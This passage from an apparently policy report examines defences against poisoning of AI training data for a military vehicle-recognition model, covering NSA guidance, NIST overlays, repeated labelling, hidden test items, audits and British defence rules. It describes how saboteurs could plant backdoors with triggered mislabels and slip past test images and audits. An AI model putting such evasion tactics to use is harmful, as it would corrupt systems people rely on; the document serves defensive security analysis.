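A hash does not help if the file already contained false data when the dataset's compiler calculated it. Wikipedia releases copies of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and leave editors no time to correct it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in random order or freezing them for review before copying, but warns that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

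For data in general, the agencies recommend anomaly detection, which looks for examples that differ statistically from the rest. This could catch a labeller who marks random launchers as lorries, because most pictures like them would be labelled differently. It would be less useful if one worker had labelled nearly every picture of an air base, since there would be few other labels to compare with that worker's.

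Another suggestion is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that dilution hardly weakened their backdoors, so this advice now looks doubtful for backdoors, though it may still hold for ordinary errors.

NSA also offers the rule of thumb that a slow decline in a model's performance suggests drift, while an abrupt one suggests an attack. This rule could miss a labeller who adds five false labels a day to data used for regular retraining, because the decline might be slow. It could also miss a backdoor, which might cause no visible change until someone used the trigger.

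The agencies suggest that buyers consider asking data and model suppliers to certify formally that their products are free from "known compromised data". A company that has never examined its data could honestly sign such a certificate. A buyer would learn more if suppliers also described how they filter their data and provided test results, which the agencies say they should ideally do. The agencies do not discuss how to vet the people who label the data.

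### A map of components and a bill of materials

Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, divided AI data into seven components:

- training data
- testing data
- the model itself
- the model's architecture, or internal design
- its weights, or parameters
- application programming interfaces, through which other programs communicate with the model
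- software development kits, the tools for building on it

Sherman wants policymakers not to focus on one component, such as weights, and neglect the others. He finds that familiar measures such as encryption, monitoring and access control would reduce many of the risks but not deal adequately with poisoned data or backdoors, which need data filtering and new tests of the model's behaviour. He also recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach, in which an organisation checks that its suppliers have both kinds of protection.

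The map might help the Army remember to guard its test images as carefully as its training images. It is less helpful for labelling because it groups the images, the labels and the class list together as training data, although different people may hold them and a leak of each would do different harm. Sherman also leaves out AI agents, so the map doesn't cover the agents that Seekr is to build for labelling NGA's images.

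A bill of materials lists each dataset, base model and software library used to build a particular model, with its supplier, version and preferably its hash. If the Army learned that a labelling vendor had employed impostors, it could search these lists for every model trained on the vendor's work. Without them, it would have to ask each contractor, and the Defense Logistics Agency got few complete answers when it asked suppliers where their goods came from.

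An inventory is only as complete as the information suppliers provide. Sheh and Geappen observed that most vendors allow little tracing of their own suppliers, so a commercial base model might take up a single line. The inventory would also normally name companies, not workers, so the Army would still need the provenance records. A detailed inventory would show a foreign intelligence service which companies to approach, so the Army would have to protect it too.

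### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is working on something closer to a checklist, called an overlay. An overlay selects security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of controls for computer systems, and adapts them to one technology. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, a category that would probably include the vehicle finder. NIST's examples are software that predicts when equipment will fail and software that screens job applicants.

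In the outline, NIST asks organisations to consider giving every training pipeline an identity not shared with any other system, and limiting automated accounts to specific datasets. It lists provenance, integrity checks and limiting input to trusted sources as further controls it may include. Neither set of controls covers staff vetting, but NIST describes the selection as incomplete and assumes that organisations have already adopted its standard controls for systems of moderate importance, which include personnel screening.

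NIST's control overlays project has progressed slowly. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal 2026, then by the end of June, but in early December the project's web page still listed the January outline as the latest document. In October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The volume for AI developers, probably the most relevant to companies that prepare training data, is planned for release fourth. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

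NIST says organisations will not have to use the overlays, but a contract could require them. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a broader set of guidelines for managing AI's cybersecurity risks, came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025.

### Repeated labelling

A signed and fully traceable label can still be false, and the surest way to find out is to have someone else look at the image. For web data, NSA similarly suggests trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

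Suppose 5 per cent of a platform's labellers are hostile. The platform draws three labellers independently for each image and accepts the majority's answer. To keep the sum simple, assume that honest labellers are always right and hostile ones always give the same wrong answer. The attackers win if at least two of the three are hostile. There are three ways to have exactly two, each with a probability of (0.05)²(0.95), and all three are hostile with a probability of (0.05)³. The total is

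3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ = 0.00725, or 0.725 per cent of images.

With five labellers, the attackers need at least three to form a majority, and the share of items they control falls to about 0.12 per cent. The table gives the result for other proportions of hostile labellers.

| Hostile labellers | Images lost with one label | With three | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
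| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.73 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 0.86 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 10.4 per cent | 5.8 per cent |

Labelling each picture more than once could make a backdoor much harder to plant. If attackers needed 250 false labels on pictures of launchers with a painted mark, and 5 per cent of labellers were hostile, the dataset would need to contain 5,000 such pictures with one label per picture, about 34,500 with three labels and about 216,000 with five. The figure of 250 comes from experiments with text, so this is only an illustration.

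Outvoted labels are also useful evidence. When one of an item's three labellers is hostile, the other two are both honest in about 90 per cent of cases. About nine in ten of the attacker's false labels would therefore remain in the records, contradicted by two matching answers.

Comparing several labellers' answers works only if the labellers are drawn independently. If one hostile subcontractor supplies all three labellers, it can decide every answer. The labels will agree, so nobody will see a reason to check them, and paying the same subcontractor for five labels instead of three won't help.

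The subcontractor's managers do not have to be hostile. If a platform has ten vendors of equal size, and hostile labellers make up 5 per cent of the whole workforce but all work for the same vendor, they are half of that vendor's staff. If the platform sends each image to a single vendor, the attackers will have a majority on half of that vendor's images, or 5 per cent of the total, which is no better than having one label per image.

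The platform could send each image to three different vendors instead. It would have to verify that the vendors did not share staff or an owner, which is difficult when contracts pass through subsidiaries and shell companies. Different vendors can also make the same honest mistake if the instructions are unclear.

At American wages, labelling a million objects three times each would cost $1.2 million instead of $400,000. It would also increase the risk of disclosure, because more people would see each image. A customer could save money by relabelling only objects in rare classes. A thousand launchers would need 2,000 extra labels, which would cost $800. But this would miss any launcher that the first labeller had called a lorry, so the customer would also have to recheck a sample of lorries.

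### Hidden test items, audits and split tasks

A labelling platform can mix in test images whose correct labels experts have already agreed on. Labellers don't know which images these are, so a saboteur risks exposure with every false label. A saboteur who mislabels half of all launchers has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten test launchers right, but one who mislabels one launcher in 20 will pass about 60 per cent of the time. A saboteur who mislabels only launchers with a painted mark will always pass unless the test images include the mark.

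Hidden test images also become less useful as workers learn to recognise them. A group with dozens of accounts could compare screens and guess that an image sent to an unusually large number of those accounts was a test. The customer would need a steady supply of new test images, and the experienced imagery analysts best able to prepare them are already scarce.

An audit examines one labeller's work over a longer period. The overall error rate is a poor way to detect sabotage, because a few false labels a day can stay within the accuracy standard in NGA's labelling contract. The direction of the errors is more useful. Honest labellers will probably confuse launchers and lorries in both directions, so an auditor should look closely at someone who only mislabels launchers as lorries. The auditor could also train a model on everyone else's labels and inspect the images where its predictions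 differ from this labeller's labels.

Splitting a task means giving each person only part of it. One worker might draw boxes around all vehicles without knowing which types matter. Others would see only the contents of a box and answer simple questions, such as whether the vehicle has tracks or carries a tube. Software that the customer controls would combine the answers into a class, so no labeller would need the class list. This mainly protects against disclosure. It may cause more honest mistakes, because the surroundings often help to identify a vehicle. The first worker could also sabotage the data simply by leaving a launcher unboxed, since nobody later in the process would see it. The customer would therefore have to repeat the first step as well.

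The percentages for these checks are calculated, not measured in real labelling projects. The wrong labels that survived review in the xView dataset are indirect evidence of how much reviewers miss. A saboteur's wrong labels could survive more often than honest mistakes if they were placed on blurred or partly hidden vehicles, where reviewers are least likely to question them. A military customer could measure the miss rate by planting wrong labels on such vehicles and counting how many the reviewers catch.

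### British defence rules

Britain helped write the 2025 guidance and also has compulsory rules of its own. All Ministry of Defence staff must apply *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a directive on dependable AI. They must ensure that someone has verified and documented the provenance of all data used to train and test a system, including third-party data. One stated purpose is to keep out vulnerabilities introduced by an adversary. Staff must also analyse the risk of poisoning and make suppliers prove their competence. The directive recommends, but does not require, that bounding boxes and labels be accurate.

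The directive also requires separate data for training, testing and final verification, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test answers. But the ministry does not require different people to label each set, so a labeller's mistakes could still count as correct answers in the final verification.

Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that AI systems acquired from outside must meet the same standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The duties apply to the ministry's staff, who must write them into contracts. Staff may adapt a requirement that a project can't meet if they assess and manage the added risk. They would probably need this exception for a commercial language model, because its developer may be unable to trace much of the training data. The directive does not specify how suppliers should vet their labellers.

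A standard contract condition, DEFCON 658, binds suppliers to separate rules on cybersecurity. The Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* (2025) requires suppliers to assess themselves with a questionnaire. Those that fall short must submit a plan with dates for improvement or explain why they can't comply. A supplier that hires a subcontractor must assess the risk of that subcontract, and the subcontractor fills in its own questionnaire. According to Ministry of Defence guidance, these duties continue to the end of the supply chain.

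The controls are in the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security for defence suppliers (Def Stan 05-138, Issue 4)* (2024), a standard meant to protect data that the supply chain generates or that passes through it. It applies to the ministry's suppliers and their subcontractors, and sets requirements for four levels of risk. The ministry clarified the scope again in a 2026 notice to industry, so some suppliers may have been unsure whether the standard covered them.

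In the hypothetical American chain, the labelling platform escaped most duties because nobody had marked the class list as CUI. Under the British rules, the AI company would probably have had to assess the platform's risk even if it sent the platform only commercial images, because the platform would be a subcontractor producing data for a defence contract. The platform would then have had to answer questions about its security and would presumably have learned that the work was for the armed forces.

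Britain also offers suppliers certification, but much of its scheme depends on self-assessment, as CMMC currently does. Even if a labelling platform answered every question honestly and protected its network well, the ministry would still need a second, unrelated company to label some of the same images as a check.
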